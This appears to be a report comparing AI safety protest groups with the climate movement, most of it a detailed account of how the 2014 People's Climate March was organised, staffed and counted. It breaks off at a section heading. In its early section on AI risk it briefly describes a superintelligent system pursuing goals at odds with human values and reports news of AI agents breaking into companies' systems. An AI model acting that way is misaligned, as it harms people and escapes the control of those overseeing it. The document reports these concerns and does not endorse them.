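# What AI Safety Advocates Can Learn from Climate Campaigns: Mass Marches, Distributed Organising and Campaign Staffing

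## The climate campaigns, the AI campaigns and the terms used to compare them

Since 2023 a handful of groups have protested and lobbied over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of their organisers look to the climate movement for a model, and some came from it. Frieda Lurken co-founded the British climate group Extinction Rebellion before she co-founded the AI campaign Pull the Plug, and Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel argued for borrowing from climate activists. He summarised what works for them as "panic, lobbying, and outrage", as quoted in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Climate campaigners also did the slower, duller work of building coalitions, training volunteers and hiring staff, and they ran out of money.

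### The climate movement from 2008 to 2026

The writer Bill McKibben and a group of students from Middlebury College in Vermont founded 350.org in 2008. The name refers to 350 parts per million, which some climate scientists regard as the safe upper limit for carbon dioxide in the air. The organisation called a worldwide day of action every year from 2009 to 2012, and volunteers ran the local events. It later fought the Keystone XL oil pipeline and pressed universities and pension funds to sell their fossil fuel shares.

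A coalition that included 350.org, trade unions and community groups held the People's Climate March in New York on 21 September 2014, two days before a United Nations climate summit. Hundreds of thousands of people took part. A march of the same name followed in Washington on 29 April 2017, the hundredth day of Donald Trump's first term.

Youth groups then led the movement. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young Americans who later campaigned for a Green New Deal, started in 2017. Fridays for Future grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strike in Stockholm in August 2018, and Extinction Rebellion, which drew people of all ages, began blocking roads and bridges in London that autumn. The school strikes peaked in September 2019, and the pandemic halted mass street protests six months later.

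The climate movement has shrunk since 2025. Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, ended its street actions that spring. 350.org announced in November 2025 that it was suspending its work in the United States and some other countries because its income had fallen. It remained open, and *No final outcome at COP31* (Quijano, 2026) gave the organisation's response to the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. The movement is now smaller than it was in 2019, so it matters which year's version an AI group means to copy.

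### What the AI campaigners fear, and what a pause would be

These campaigners use "catastrophic risk" to mean harm up to and including human extinction. Morgan (2026), reporting for the magazine UnHerd, describes two routes to it. In the first, developers build a system far more capable than people, and it pursues goals that do not quite match human values, at human expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills people in the process. In the second, somebody deliberately uses a powerful system to cause war, disease or economic collapse. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes stress that companies are racing each other towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) before anyone knows how to control it.

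They differ on how soon they expect this. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks extinction could come within two years. In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic researchers reached the general press. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put the odds at more than 10% within a decade, while Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, wrote of 10% by the end of the decade. The second timeframe leaves a campaign about four years instead of ten, which would make a ten-year plan of little use.

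The best-known demand is a pause. PauseAI (2024) spelled out a version of it in some detail:

- Governments meet at a summit and agree a treaty, which all UN member states sign.
- The treaty sets up an international agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must approve large training runs and the release of new models.
- Nobody may train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety can be guaranteed.
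- Inspectors check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres.

Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images, fall outside the ban. The GPT-4 threshold is out of date because companies have long since released much stronger models, and da Rui and Fournes refer instead to a moratorium on training "the most capable systems". The 2024 text urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause right away, although it argued that only a global pause could last. The 2026 post, by contrast, rules out asking for a unilateral pause, because critics can too easily answer that the West would stop and China would win.

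### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, starting from a server on the chat platform Discord, and Maxime Fournes now runs it. PauseAI US, whose executive director is Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. StopAI's founders met through PauseAI, which requires its members to obey the law, and started their own group because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Morgan recounts that an internal dispute in November 2025 ended with StopAI expelling one of its founders, and that OpenAI locked down its offices after a member of the group warned police that the founder might be a danger to people at AI companies. StopAI restated its commitment to non-violence and spent the following months regrouping, with advice from members of Extinction Rebellion.

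Pull the Plug is the AI campaign closest to the climate groups. Lurken and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull The Plug's website, *Let People Control AI*, describes the group as neither against technology nor anti-AI, and leads with misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres rather than extinction. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that Extinction Rebellion co-organised the group's march through London on 5 December 2026.

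A group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The next month, one of its organisers spoke outside OpenAI's office at a rally for a freeze on AI development. A newer group, Irreplaceable, organised that rally. According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to push for federal legislation.

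| Group | Demand | Method | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the most advanced general-purpose AI | Lawful protest, volunteer groups, some contact with politicians | London rally on 21 November 2026, in Mills |
| PauseAI US | A pause on human-level AI | Protests and messages aimed at both US parties | A mention as a separate body in 2026, in da Rui and Fournes |
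| StopAI | A permanent international ban on human-level AI and superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors | Regrouping in February 2026, in Morgan |
| ControlAI | A halt to the development of superintelligence | Policy proposals and briefings for politicians | A mention as a working policy group in 2026, in da Rui and Fournes |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with binding power over AI policy | Non-violent marches, open to anyone with a grievance about AI | London march on 5 December 2026, in Mills |
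| Stop the AI Race | An end to the race between AI companies | Rallies outside companies and conferences | San Francisco rally on 20 October 2026, in KQED |

PauseAI, Pull the Plug and Stop the AI Race were all protesting on the street in the last quarter of 2026. PauseAI's survival had been in doubt, because da Rui and Fournes had warned that its money would last only until October. The evidence for the other three groups is older or indirect. They may well be active, but their status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

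### Mobilising and organising

Campaigners use "mobilising" and "organising" loosely, but the difference matters for most of this report. Mobilising means getting many people to take one action, such as attending a march or signing a petition. Organising means training people to lead and to recruit others, so that a group can act again without outside help. The political scientist Hahrie Han drew a similar distinction in a 2014 book on how associations develop activists, and da Rui and Fournes use it to explain why PauseAI wants organisers who train the next organisers.

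The rush to join PauseAI's British branch in September 2026 was a clear case of mobilising. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after news of AI agents breaking into companies' systems. Each took one step, alone, in response to the news. PauseAI's German branch, by contrast, is clearly organising when it starts a local group. An experienced volunteer plans a first event with people in a new city, travels there and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national branch makes sure it can survive if its leader moves away.

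Other cases are harder to class. On 2 December 2026, Pull the Plug combined placard-making for its march with the monthly meeting of its London local group, which included a discussion of plans for the coming year. The placard-making mobilised people for the march, but anyone who left with a job to do in January had also been organised. A petition can work the same way. If the campaign only counts the signatures and hands them in, it has mobilised people. If it sorts them by postcode, phones the keenest signer in each town and teaches that person to call a meeting, it has used the petition to organise. The distinction depends on who could run the next event, which can hardly be judged from the number of names collected.

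### The inside game and the outside game

Campaigners play the inside game when they seek change by advising companies and officials, and the outside game when they put public pressure on them. Both can have the same target, such as Anthropic, which employs people who work on AI safety from within and has also faced protests. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the tenth day of a hunger strike. Two weeks earlier, more than 100 people had demonstrated there as the company's shares began trading. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

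The inside/outside distinction is separate from the distinction between mobilising and organising. A march is an outside tactic that mobilises people. Training volunteers to meet regularly with their own member of parliament is a form of organising that falls somewhere between inside and outside.

AI safety began with the inside game partly because there was no concerned public to mobilise. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the idea that AI might cause extinction was mostly confined to theorists and philosophers. The people who held this view were often researchers, who could get jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and who worried about being taken seriously. Temperament also played a part. Elmore has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

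The insider approach also had some success. Transformer credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the EU's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from the leading companies to test their models. Safety researchers inside the companies obtained computing power for their work. But the Trump administration rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken parts of its law. Climate groups had a similar setback in 2010, when a carbon-trading bill that large environmental organisations had spent years negotiating failed in the US Senate.

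PauseAI's case for the outside game starts from this weakness. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They conclude that good briefings fail without voter support. One politician's remark is weak evidence for that, and the organisation reporting it was using it to raise funds. The commentator Anton Leicht, by contrast, expects a mass movement to confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals and embarrass the insiders.

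### When a practice transfers

A practice transfers from climate to AI if the conditions that made it work for climate are also present for AI. This is a stricter test than whether an AI group can copy the practice, since any group can announce a march. If a climate march filled up because unions and churches brought their members, the practice does not transfer to an AI group without such partners. The test also requires that the practice worked for climate, which is not always clear. Five conditions come up repeatedly.

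The first is a large concerned public. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. PauseAI's 2024 proposal cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. However, answering a poll takes little effort, so these figures do little to show how many people would give up a day to campaign.

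Campaigns can also recruit from existing organisations, and AI groups have begun to find some. Irreplaceable has union and civil rights founders, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan supported a joint march by Pull the Plug and PauseAI in London in February 2026.

Money is scarcer for the AI campaigns. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 in about three years, while Leading the Future, a network of US political funds with backers from the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

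Time may be even scarcer. 350.org was six years old at the time of the People's Climate March, whereas Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass in two to three years. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by how quickly the campaign against the slave trade changed public opinion, but that campaign took twenty years to get from its founding committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807.

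The last condition is a clear target. Climate campaigners disagree about a lot, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that they stay united because they share one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could ever settle on one. Speakers at the October rally outside OpenAI called for a freeze on AI development, but one sign there read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

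## How the People's Climate March was organised

The organisers of the People's Climate March filled the street without agreeing on a specific demand. Jenny Marienau, 350.org's US campus field manager, explained in Arjomand's *Behind the People's Climate March* (2014) that the coalition was so broad that its only common request was for climate action now. Almost anyone could join on those terms. The organisers spent about eight months giving groups a reason to come, a place in the march and a way to get to Manhattan.

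### From the UN summit to the public call

The organisers scheduled the march for the Sunday before a United Nations climate summit. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had announced in September 2013 that world leaders would meet in New York on 23 September 2014. Leslie Cagan, the march's national coordinator, had worked on big demonstrations since 1967. She explained in Emerson's *So You Want to Organize a Very Large Protest March* (2016) that plenty of causes deserve a march on any given day, but people need a reason to turn out on a particular day. The summit gave them one and guaranteed press interest. Cagan also wanted people who had never protested to find it easy to join, which meant having a permit and little risk of arrest.

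Planning talks were under way by January 2014. Ananda Lee Tan (2015), in *Designing Social Movements for Impact*, recalls that the national green groups wanted crowds like those that had disrupted the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in 1999. He reminded them that activists had spent most of a decade on the groundwork for Seattle. He and his colleagues advised them that in New York they would need the community groups that had organised the city's neighbourhoods for decades. 350.org and the Sierra Club, one of the oldest American environmental organisations, agreed to work with those groups under the Jemez Principles, a short set of rules from 1996 that include organising from the bottom up and letting people speak for themselves. Young (2015), in *Building solidarity and growing a movement*, traces the march to this partnership between mainstream environmentalists and frontline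 groups, the organisations of communities most directly harmed by pollution or climate change.

At first the coalition had not decided to march. A rally or a simple conference was also possible, according to Waging Nonviolence's *After the People's Climate March, it is time to demand more* (2014), written by a member of the early coordinating body. A "host committee" took on much of the organising. *To change everything, it takes everyone* (Falzon, Maron and colleagues, 2018) reports that two New York alliances convened it, one of labour and community groups and one of environmental justice groups. For at least six months its members held weekly calls with people from more than 100 organisations, though they later fell out over who really made the decisions.

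On 21 May, Bill McKibben publicly called on readers of *Rolling Stone* to come to New York for the weekend of 20 and 21 September. He named both days because the city had not yet agreed to either. 350.org and Avaaz, an online campaign group, issued the call and provided most of the money. When the call went out, the organisers had been talking to each other for four months and to the police for about one month.

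The organisers held the formal launch in Times Square on 30 July. *Rally in Times Square this Wednesday to Launch the Largest Climate March* (2014) lists speakers from two large branches of the service workers' union, the electricians' union, the Sierra Club, faith groups and districts that Hurricane Sandy had flooded in 2012.

### Why the organisers recruited organisations first

About two-thirds of the organisations that endorsed the march signed up in the final month. On 20 August there were 550, according to a notice to grant-makers quoted in Wrong Kind of Green's *Have a Question about the State of Play on the People's* (2014), a blog post hostile to the march. In the last week, Marienau put the number at over 1,100. The organisers' final tally, in *People's Climate March participation by the numbers* (2015), was 1,574, including 80 trade unions. An endorsement may require only the use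 of a group's name, so the total overstates how many groups did any work.

Even so, organisations gather a crowd faster than individual recruitment can. The target was 100,000 marchers. To reach it by phoning strangers, 50 people would each have to persuade 67 a day for a month, and then make sure they all came. The march would also reach its target if 1,574 organisations each brought 64 people.

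An organisation also has advantages over an outside recruiter. It has its members' addresses and scheduled meetings where someone can pass round a sign-up sheet. Members know the person asking them. If their union or church books a coach, someone there has 50 seats to fill and a good reason to ring them, whereas nobody notices when a stranger who clicked "attending" on a website stays at home.

Cagan thought that people who come with a group could make a march large, but that it took people with no affiliation to make it enormous. An unaffiliated marcher has taken a leaflet, heard something on the radio and received the same notice from a dozen email lists. Organisations usually own those lists, so they can bring out many people who would never describe themselves as members.

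### A place in the line for every group

The coalition planned by constituency from early on. Marienau described separate "tables" at which young people, New York groups and others worked out what they wanted from the march before designing it together. The website also let visitors pick an identity (Quaker, vegan, skater) or a concern (bees, fracking, science) and find others who shared it, according to *Seeking Visibility in a Big Tent* (Thorson, Edgerly and colleagues, 2016).

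On the day, the organisers turned these categories into six sections along Central Park West, each with its own slogan. From front to back they were:

- "Frontlines of Crisis, Forefront of Change": indigenous peoples and other frontline groups.
- "We Can Build the Future": trade unions, families, students and older people.
- "We Have Solutions": renewable energy, food, water and general environmental groups.
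- "We Know Who Is Responsible": peace groups and campaigners against corporations.
- "The Debate Is Over": scientists and interfaith groups.
- "To Change Everything, We Need Everyone": city boroughs, other states, LGBT groups and anyone left over.

According to *How do you transform a mass mobilization of thousands of voices*, Gan Golan, a lead organiser of the march's arts group, feared that hundreds of separate messages would cancel each other out and that groups would fight over who went first. He proposed arranging the march as a story in chapters, with big banners and parachutes marking the front of each section. Groups could then keep their own messages, and the coalition did not have to agree on a single one.

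Golan believes the story worked and that the press repeated whole passages of it word for word, but he is judging his own idea. In a narrower study, Thorson and colleagues collected 107,745 tweets containing the word "climate" from the day before the march to the day after it. They found that the organisers had succeeded in drawing the conversation together under a few shared hashtags, but they also found missed chances to connect the different camps.

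### The permit and the route

Cagan advises organisers to bring the police a proposed route and never to ask them where to march. She also recommends having a second plan, and negotiators whom the coalition trusts to walk out and come back a week later. The organisers wanted to march from Columbus Circle through Times Square and perhaps on to Union Square, but the police ruled out Times Square at the start. According to Gotham Gazette's *March Shows Changing Climate for City Protest*, the talks began in April and lasted more than four months. Union and community leaders bypassed the police and appealed to City Hall, where they found the new mayor's staff friendlier than the last mayor's, but they did not get permission to march through Times Square.

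The agreed route went east from Columbus Circle on 59th Street, south down Sixth Avenue, west along 42nd Street past the southern edge of Times Square, and down 11th Avenue to 34th Street (Kosmos Journal, *Logistics*, 2014). It was a little over two miles long and ended in a part of Manhattan with no political significance. A lawyer from the city's civil liberties union sat in on the negotiations for free.

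Instead of a closing rally, the organisers held five or six small ones along the assembly area, all under a single sound permit. The police had a list of the churches on Central Park West, and the organisers moved loudspeakers a block up or down to avoid disturbing Sunday services. Climate Action Network's *Ban Ki-moon, US Senators, and Celebrities join over 100,000 people* (2014) lists separate gatherings that fed into the march, including a union rally on Broadway and an interfaith service on 58th Street. Coaches dropped people at 86th Street and parked near 34th, close to the finish. The planners also had to place water stations, portable toilets, giant video screens, barricades and two wheelchair points, and to agree where Ban Ki-moon and other dignitaries could join halfway along.

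Two days before the march, three organisers met about sixty officials from the police, parks, sanitation and transport departments. When an officer asked whether there would be any animals, Cagan said there would be some dogs but nothing big. Later that day the march's labour coordinator rang her to say that the Teamsters, whose members drive the carriages in Central Park, wanted to bring a horse and carriage. She thought a horse in a dense crowd was a bad idea, but it mattered to the unions, so she called the police back and got permission.

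### Volunteers, buses, art and press

Organisers recruited volunteers at mass meetings. According to the notice on Common Dreams (2014), the last one, on 10 September, was expected to draw more than 500 people, who would hear each constituency's plans and take on jobs before the march. Cagan pressed for leaflets and for posters in corner shops because she thought campaigners overrated online organising. She planned two days of leafleting at as many subway stations as possible, though a year later she was not sure it had happened. Volunteers did not do all of this work. A writer for the magazine The Point describes becoming a canvasser two weeks before the march by answering an advertisement.

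Transport grew along with the list of endorsers. The organisers had listed 374 buses and trains in the last week and 617 buses, trains and vans by the end. Brune, who then led the Sierra Club, writes in *People's Climate March* (2014) that he met 150 people who had come 800 miles overnight from Chicago on three coaches. At 50 people each, the 617 vehicles would have carried about 31,000, though this is a rough estimate because vans hold fewer and trains hold more. The same tally has 19,482 people from frontline communities arriving on 61 buses, but at least one of those numbers is wrong, because that would be 319 people to a bus.

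The artists had their own network, People's Climate Arts. Rachel Schragis, a member, got involved through people she knew, as many of the marchers did. She told Thompson (2015), in *ART & ACTIVISM People's Climate Arts with Nato Thompson*, that she first heard about the march from local organisers and people at 350.org.

Avaaz bought subway advertisements, which Waging Nonviolence put at roughly a tenth of the transit system's advertising space. One ad, a question about what would put bankers and hipsters in the same march, annoyed many of the people working on the march. The organisers later counted 13,000 news items and 409,796 tweets in the week of the march. Neither number shows how many people came because of something they had read.

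### Staff and money

The coalition hired Cagan about six months before the march and kept adding staff until September. She guesses that 40 to 50 people were working full time in the march's office during the last month. Some were on the march's own payroll, and 350.org, Avaaz, the Sierra Club and a few others lent the rest. Several of these groups assumed that their employees would sit in the shared office and recruit for their own organisation, and it took a few months to get everyone working as one team.

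A mass march can take less than six months to organise. Cagan started work on the New York march against the Iraq war in the first week of January 2003, in a nearly empty room lent by a union, and the march took place on 15 February. By then about 25 people were working on it full time. War was approaching, and an anti-war coalition could call on people who were already alarmed.

The cost of the climate march is much harder to establish. The organisers do not seem to have published a total budget for either 2014 or 2017, and only some details are public. Avaaz paid for the video screens, which Cagan calls the most expensive item at a big march. A ZNetwork article hostile to the campaign put the cost of the subway posters at $220,000, citing one unnamed source. For the 2017 march, the Hewlett Foundation's *Greenfaith* (2017) records a grant of $1 million, made seven weeks beforehand to the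 religious charity that handled the coalition's money. That grant was not the full cost of the march, and it ran for twelve months and also covered events around the country. Even a central budget would leave out lent staff, free legal help and coaches paid for by local groups.

### How many people came

The line of marchers was meant to stretch from 60th Street to 86th Street, but it reached 93rd. At a quarter to two, more than two hours after the start, the back had not moved. The organisers eventually texted people to ask them to leave before 11th Avenue because the march was too big for the planned finish, as a marcher recalled in BuildingGreen's *A View from Inside the Climate March* (2014).

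At about three o'clock the organisers announced a count of 310,000. The press release, *Official Crowd Count*, describes a formula that combined the crowd's density and area with the speed and length of the march. Thirty-five spotters supplied the data, and the organisers added about 10% for people on pavements and in side streets. A *New York Times* report, reposted by Ethical Markets as *Taking a Call for Climate Change to the Streets*, gave the total as 311,000. The organisers then credited the formula to a Carnegie Mellon professor, but he had read up on the subject and suggested some options, and had never counted a crowd before.

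Hours later, 350.org raised the figure to nearly 400,000, Grist reported. Marshals had radioed in that people had left the packed assembly area before the count, which therefore missed them. Cagan, going by 45 years of experience, thought that between 350,000 and 400,000 people had come.

Both figures look too high. InsideClimate News' *NYC Climate March Tops Expectations* (2014) put the flow at Columbus Circle at about ten people a second. By the organisers' own tally, the march took four hours and five minutes to pass midtown. At ten people a second, 147,000 would have passed in that time, and 310,000 would have required a flow of 21 a second. Two experienced crowd counters on Sixth Avenue, who sampled the flow for three minutes at a time, counted 106,500 and then added a fifth for people they had missed, for a total of about 125,000.

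People who gave up waiting or stayed at a side rally never passed those points, so the true attendance was probably higher than an estimate based on the flow. But it is very unlikely that they outnumbered the marchers, so the usual claim of "hundreds of thousands" rests on the organisers' figures. Even 125,000 people exceeded the organisers' target, and far exceeded the 50,000 they claimed for the largest previous American climate rally, in 2013.

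The totals for the rest of the world also vary. The organisers' later tally gives 2,646 events in 162 countries. Their release on the day gives the same number of events but 156 countries, while Climate Action Network's *Conservative Crowd Count* (2014) gives 2,800 events in 160. Estimates of worldwide attendance reached about 600,000 including New York, which leaves an average of roughly 110 people per event elsewhere. Turnout varied widely, with about 30,000 in Melbourne alone. The organisers had asked people within reach of nine big cities, including London and Lagos, to join the main march there instead of starting their own. Some of the local planners had attended a training programme that 350.org ran in 2013.

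### Who was in the crowd

The best evidence on the marchers is a survey by the sociologist Dana Fisher, reported in *Studying Large-Scale Protest*. Twelve researchers covered all six sections of the assembly area and approached every fifth adult, which kept them from picking people who looked friendly. They collected 468 completed surveys, a response rate of 84%. A sample that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The survey leaves out children and anyone who joined further along the route.

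Fisher found that the marchers were highly educated, mostly female and politically liberal, with the most common ages in the mid-20s and the 60s. About 47% came from the New York metropolitan area and 5% from abroad. Even if only 125,000 people marched, about 66,000 came from outside the area. That is roughly twice as many as the 617 vehicles are likely to have carried, so most visitors must have made their own way.

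Nearly half of the marchers had heard about the event from someone they knew, and about a third from an organisation or group. Flyers and posters came next, ahead of social media and websites, which supports Cagan's insistence on printed publicity. Only 12% came alone. These answers fit the case for recruiting through organisations but do not settle it, because friends and relatives reached more people than organisations did, and the survey did not record how those friends and relatives had heard. Golan thinks that most participants were unaffiliated.

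For 37% of those surveyed, this was their first protest in five years. Even on the lowest crowd estimate, that share is about 46,000 people. The survey question did not cover earlier years, and with so many people in their 60s in the crowd, some of the people campaigners like to call newcomers must have been returning after a long break.

The march mostly drew people who were already politically active, though many of them had not marched for years, if ever. In the previous year, 82% of the marchers surveyed had signed a petition and 57% had contacted an elected representative, compared with 35% and 22% of Americans. The national figures are several years older than the survey, but the gaps are too wide for that to explain them.

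### The Washington march of 2017

By 2017 the coalition called itself the People's Climate Movement. In January it announced a second march, which it held in Washington on 29 April, President Trump's hundredth day in office. There was no summit to time the march around, so the coalition chose a date that journalists were certain to write about.

*March for Climate, Jobs + Justice* (2017), the Peoples Climate Movement's toolkit for local organisers, shows that the planners reused much from the earlier march. They kept the Jemez Principles, the slogan about needing everyone, the tables, the art workshops and the coaches, and they put frontline groups first. They told each local organiser to approach environmental, faith, labour, youth and peace groups. Volunteer "bus captains" could apply for a subsidy.

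They also changed several things. The toolkit calls for "a common platform and message", which the 2014 march had deliberately done without. It also presents the march as one step in building a lasting movement. Its timeline runs from actions on inauguration day through a planning meeting in February, a town hall in March and local events during the April congressional recess to an entry after the march for "May & Beyond". Organisers could get their own tracking codes for sign-ups, which would let the central team see who was recruiting.

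The biggest change was in the help for marches elsewhere. According to the toolkit, the organisers wanted everyone who could to go to Washington, and people who lived too far away to hold a sister march and still try to send a bus. Purpose, a consultancy that had supported sister marches inspired by the Women's March that January, spent two months coaching hundreds of local organisers, many of whom had never run a protest. Purpose's *Transforming a Moment into a Movement* (2017) reports more than 200,000 marchers in Washington and 100,000 more at over 370 sister marches. That is about 270 people per sister march, well over twice the 2014 average. However, Purpose was describing its own success and didn't explain how either count was made.

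No staff total for 2017 seems to be public. The work still relied on people hired at short notice. In Baltimore, Katie Mettle became the temporary campus coordinator only two weeks before the march (Sierra Club, 2017). Fisher kept surveying crowds and found that 25% to 30% of people at Washington marches in that period were protesting for the first time, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *A scientist who studies protest says 'the resistance' isn't slowing down*. That range covers marches on several issues, so it cannot show whether the second climate march drew a smaller share of newcomers than the first.

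### What a march of this size needed

The figures are for New York in 2014 unless marked otherwise.

- **A date that already mattered:** a UN summit two days later; in 2017, the president's hundredth day.
- **Time:** about eight months from the first talks and four from the public call; about three from the announcement in 2017.
- **Organisations:** 1,574 endorsers, of which 80 were unions.
- **Paid staff:** 40 to 50 full time in the last month, by Cagan's guess, including those on loan.
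- **Volunteers:** no total; organisers expected more than 500 at the last mass meeting.
- **A permit:** more than four months of talks with the police, and a lawyer who worked for nothing.
- **Transport:** 617 buses, trains and vans.
- **Equipment:** five or six sound systems, plus video screens, toilets and water stations, with no published cost.
- **Publicity:** perhaps $220,000 for subway posters, on the word of one unnamed source.
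- **Local organisers elsewhere:** enough for 2,646 events; in 2017, hundreds of people for more than 370 marches.
- **Money overall:** no published total for either march; one grant of $1 million in 2017.

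## Coalitions: who decides, who pays and what the message may say

A coalition is a group of separate organisations that agree to run a campaign or an event together. Each keeps its own name, staff and bank account, but gives up some control over whatever they share. An organisation that only endorses an event lends its name and may bring its members, but takes no part in the decisions and gives up almost nothing. In a merger, the partners give up their independence to become one body with one budget, and none of them can leave and take its old name with it.

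An endorser that dislikes the posters can ask to be removed from the list of endorsers, but a coalition partner can delay the posters. Only a fraction of the organisations that endorsed the People's Climate March joined the weekly planning calls, and far fewer had real power over the plans.

Coalitions break easily. For *Blueprint for a Multiracial, Cross-Class Climate Movement*, Smithson-Stanley and Zhou (2025) studied five American climate coalitions at state and city level and interviewed people who run coalitions. They found that partners are sometimes held together only by an informal agreement or a funder's insistence, and often have not agreed how to handle conflicts between them. They advise partners to settle the awkward questions first: who is in, who decides, which policies a member could never accept, and how the poorer members will pay for their share of the work. They also advise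 discussing what will happen to the coalition when the campaign ends. The organisers of the 2014 march settled some of these questions in advance and fought about the others.

### The two camps and the Jemez principles

The partners had reason to mistrust each other. Falzon and colleagues trace the split to the UN climate talks of the 1990s, when most campaigners relied on scientific arguments and the UN. Some activists lost faith in that approach and began linking climate change with poverty, race and trade. Open conflict between the two sides at the 2009 Copenhagen summit weakened both. Young, who interviewed core organisers of the march for her thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls the two sides the Climate Action camp, led by privileged white environmentalists, and the Climate Justice camp, led by frontline communities of colour. The large environmental organisations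 had far more money.

They agreed to work under rules that came from the poorer camp. In 1996 indigenous activists and other frontline groups met in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico and drafted principles for national organisations that wanted to join their fight against globalisation. Tan lists five of them: be inclusive, organise from the bottom up, let people speak for themselves, act in solidarity, and build just relationships. The principles describe how groups should treat each other, but they don't specify who votes, who breaks a tie or who approves spending. "Bottom-up", for example, could mean that a neighbourhood group may veto a poster, or only that it will be consulted.

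Building Equity and Alignment for Impact had brought some leaders from the two camps together with foundations the year before. It had already adopted the Jemez principles, and it wanted funders to share more money with grassroots groups. Tan credits it with a pivotal role in getting 350.org and the Sierra Club to accept the principles for the march, though he is not a neutral source because he helped to convene it.

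The partners agreed to put frontline communities at the centre of the march before they had decided to hold one. According to the organiser who wrote for Waging Nonviolence, they promised that Black, Latino and indigenous people would walk at the head of any march and have a dominant say in decisions from the beginning.

The partners kept the first half. Climate Justice Alliance (2014), a network of frontline groups, describes young people of colour from local organisations leading the march with tall painted sunflowers. People from communities damaged by Hurricane Sandy came next, followed by a large indigenous contingent. Participants disagree about whether the partners kept the second half.

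### Who made the decisions

The organiser's account in Waging Nonviolence describes the host committee's decline. The committee began as the leadership of the coalition and debated the march's message. Then the political discussion stopped, and its weekly meetings turned to handing out flyers and planning pep rallies. A second committee of paid community organisers and staff from the established organisations had formed, and members of the host committee could not find out who sat on it. The organiser blames rival models of organising and the gap in money between the large organisations and the grassroots groups.

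Tomás Garduño, one of the committee's two convenors, gave a different version. Four days before the march, he told Falzon and colleagues by email that the host committee had decided the message, the date and the route. Falzon and colleagues could not check this, since they observed only the weekend itself. Garduño probably overstated the committee's role, because the UN's calendar largely determined the date and the police helped decide the route.

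Climate Justice Alliance thanks a "Mobilization Support Team" that included 350.org, Avaaz, the Sierra Club, the service workers' union and Garduño's organisation. It names three people who represented the frontline groups on the team: Tan, Elizabeth Yeampierre of the Brooklyn group UPROSE, and Eddie Bautista, the host committee's other convenor. This team was probably the second committee. If so, the frontline groups sat on it alongside the funders, and both convenors' organisations belonged to both committees. Garduño could then have sincerely seen the decisions as the host committee's, while its ordinary members saw them being made elsewhere. On this reading, the dispute was more between leaders and everyone else than between rich and poor organisations.

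The arrangement lasted, and the same team came to govern the People's Climate Movement. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, later listed fifteen organisations on the team, including the Indigenous Environmental Network, Climate Justice Alliance and two unions.

Young's judgement is more favourable than the Waging Nonviolence writer's. She concludes that the planners dealt directly with the old quarrels over trust, leadership, funding, framing and strategy, and that this led to fairer procedures and lasting relationships. But she interviewed core organisers, the people most likely to have taken part in the decisions. She also finished in 2015, which was early to judge whether the relationships had lasted.

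Funding the march gave some partners influence that the host committee could not take away. 350.org and Avaaz paid for most of it, and any group could also act outside the coalition. Avaaz's subway advertisements became the most visible publicity for the march, and in the Waging Nonviolence writer's view they cancelled out the host committee's long discussions about the message. Ian Keigh, a campaign director at Avaaz, defended the advertisements as a way to make marching feel like part of a normal day. Grassroots groups also benefited from the larger groups' money. An artist painting banners the night before the march told Falzon and colleagues that he understood the complaints about big environmental groups, but that they paid for the infrastructure that let smaller ones organise.

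An equal vote on the message gives coalition partners little control over it if one of them can afford to buy a tenth of the subway's advertising space. A coalition whose members have unequal budgets therefore needs a rule about what each may publish in the coalition's name, and the Jemez principles did not include one.

### The argument over having no demands

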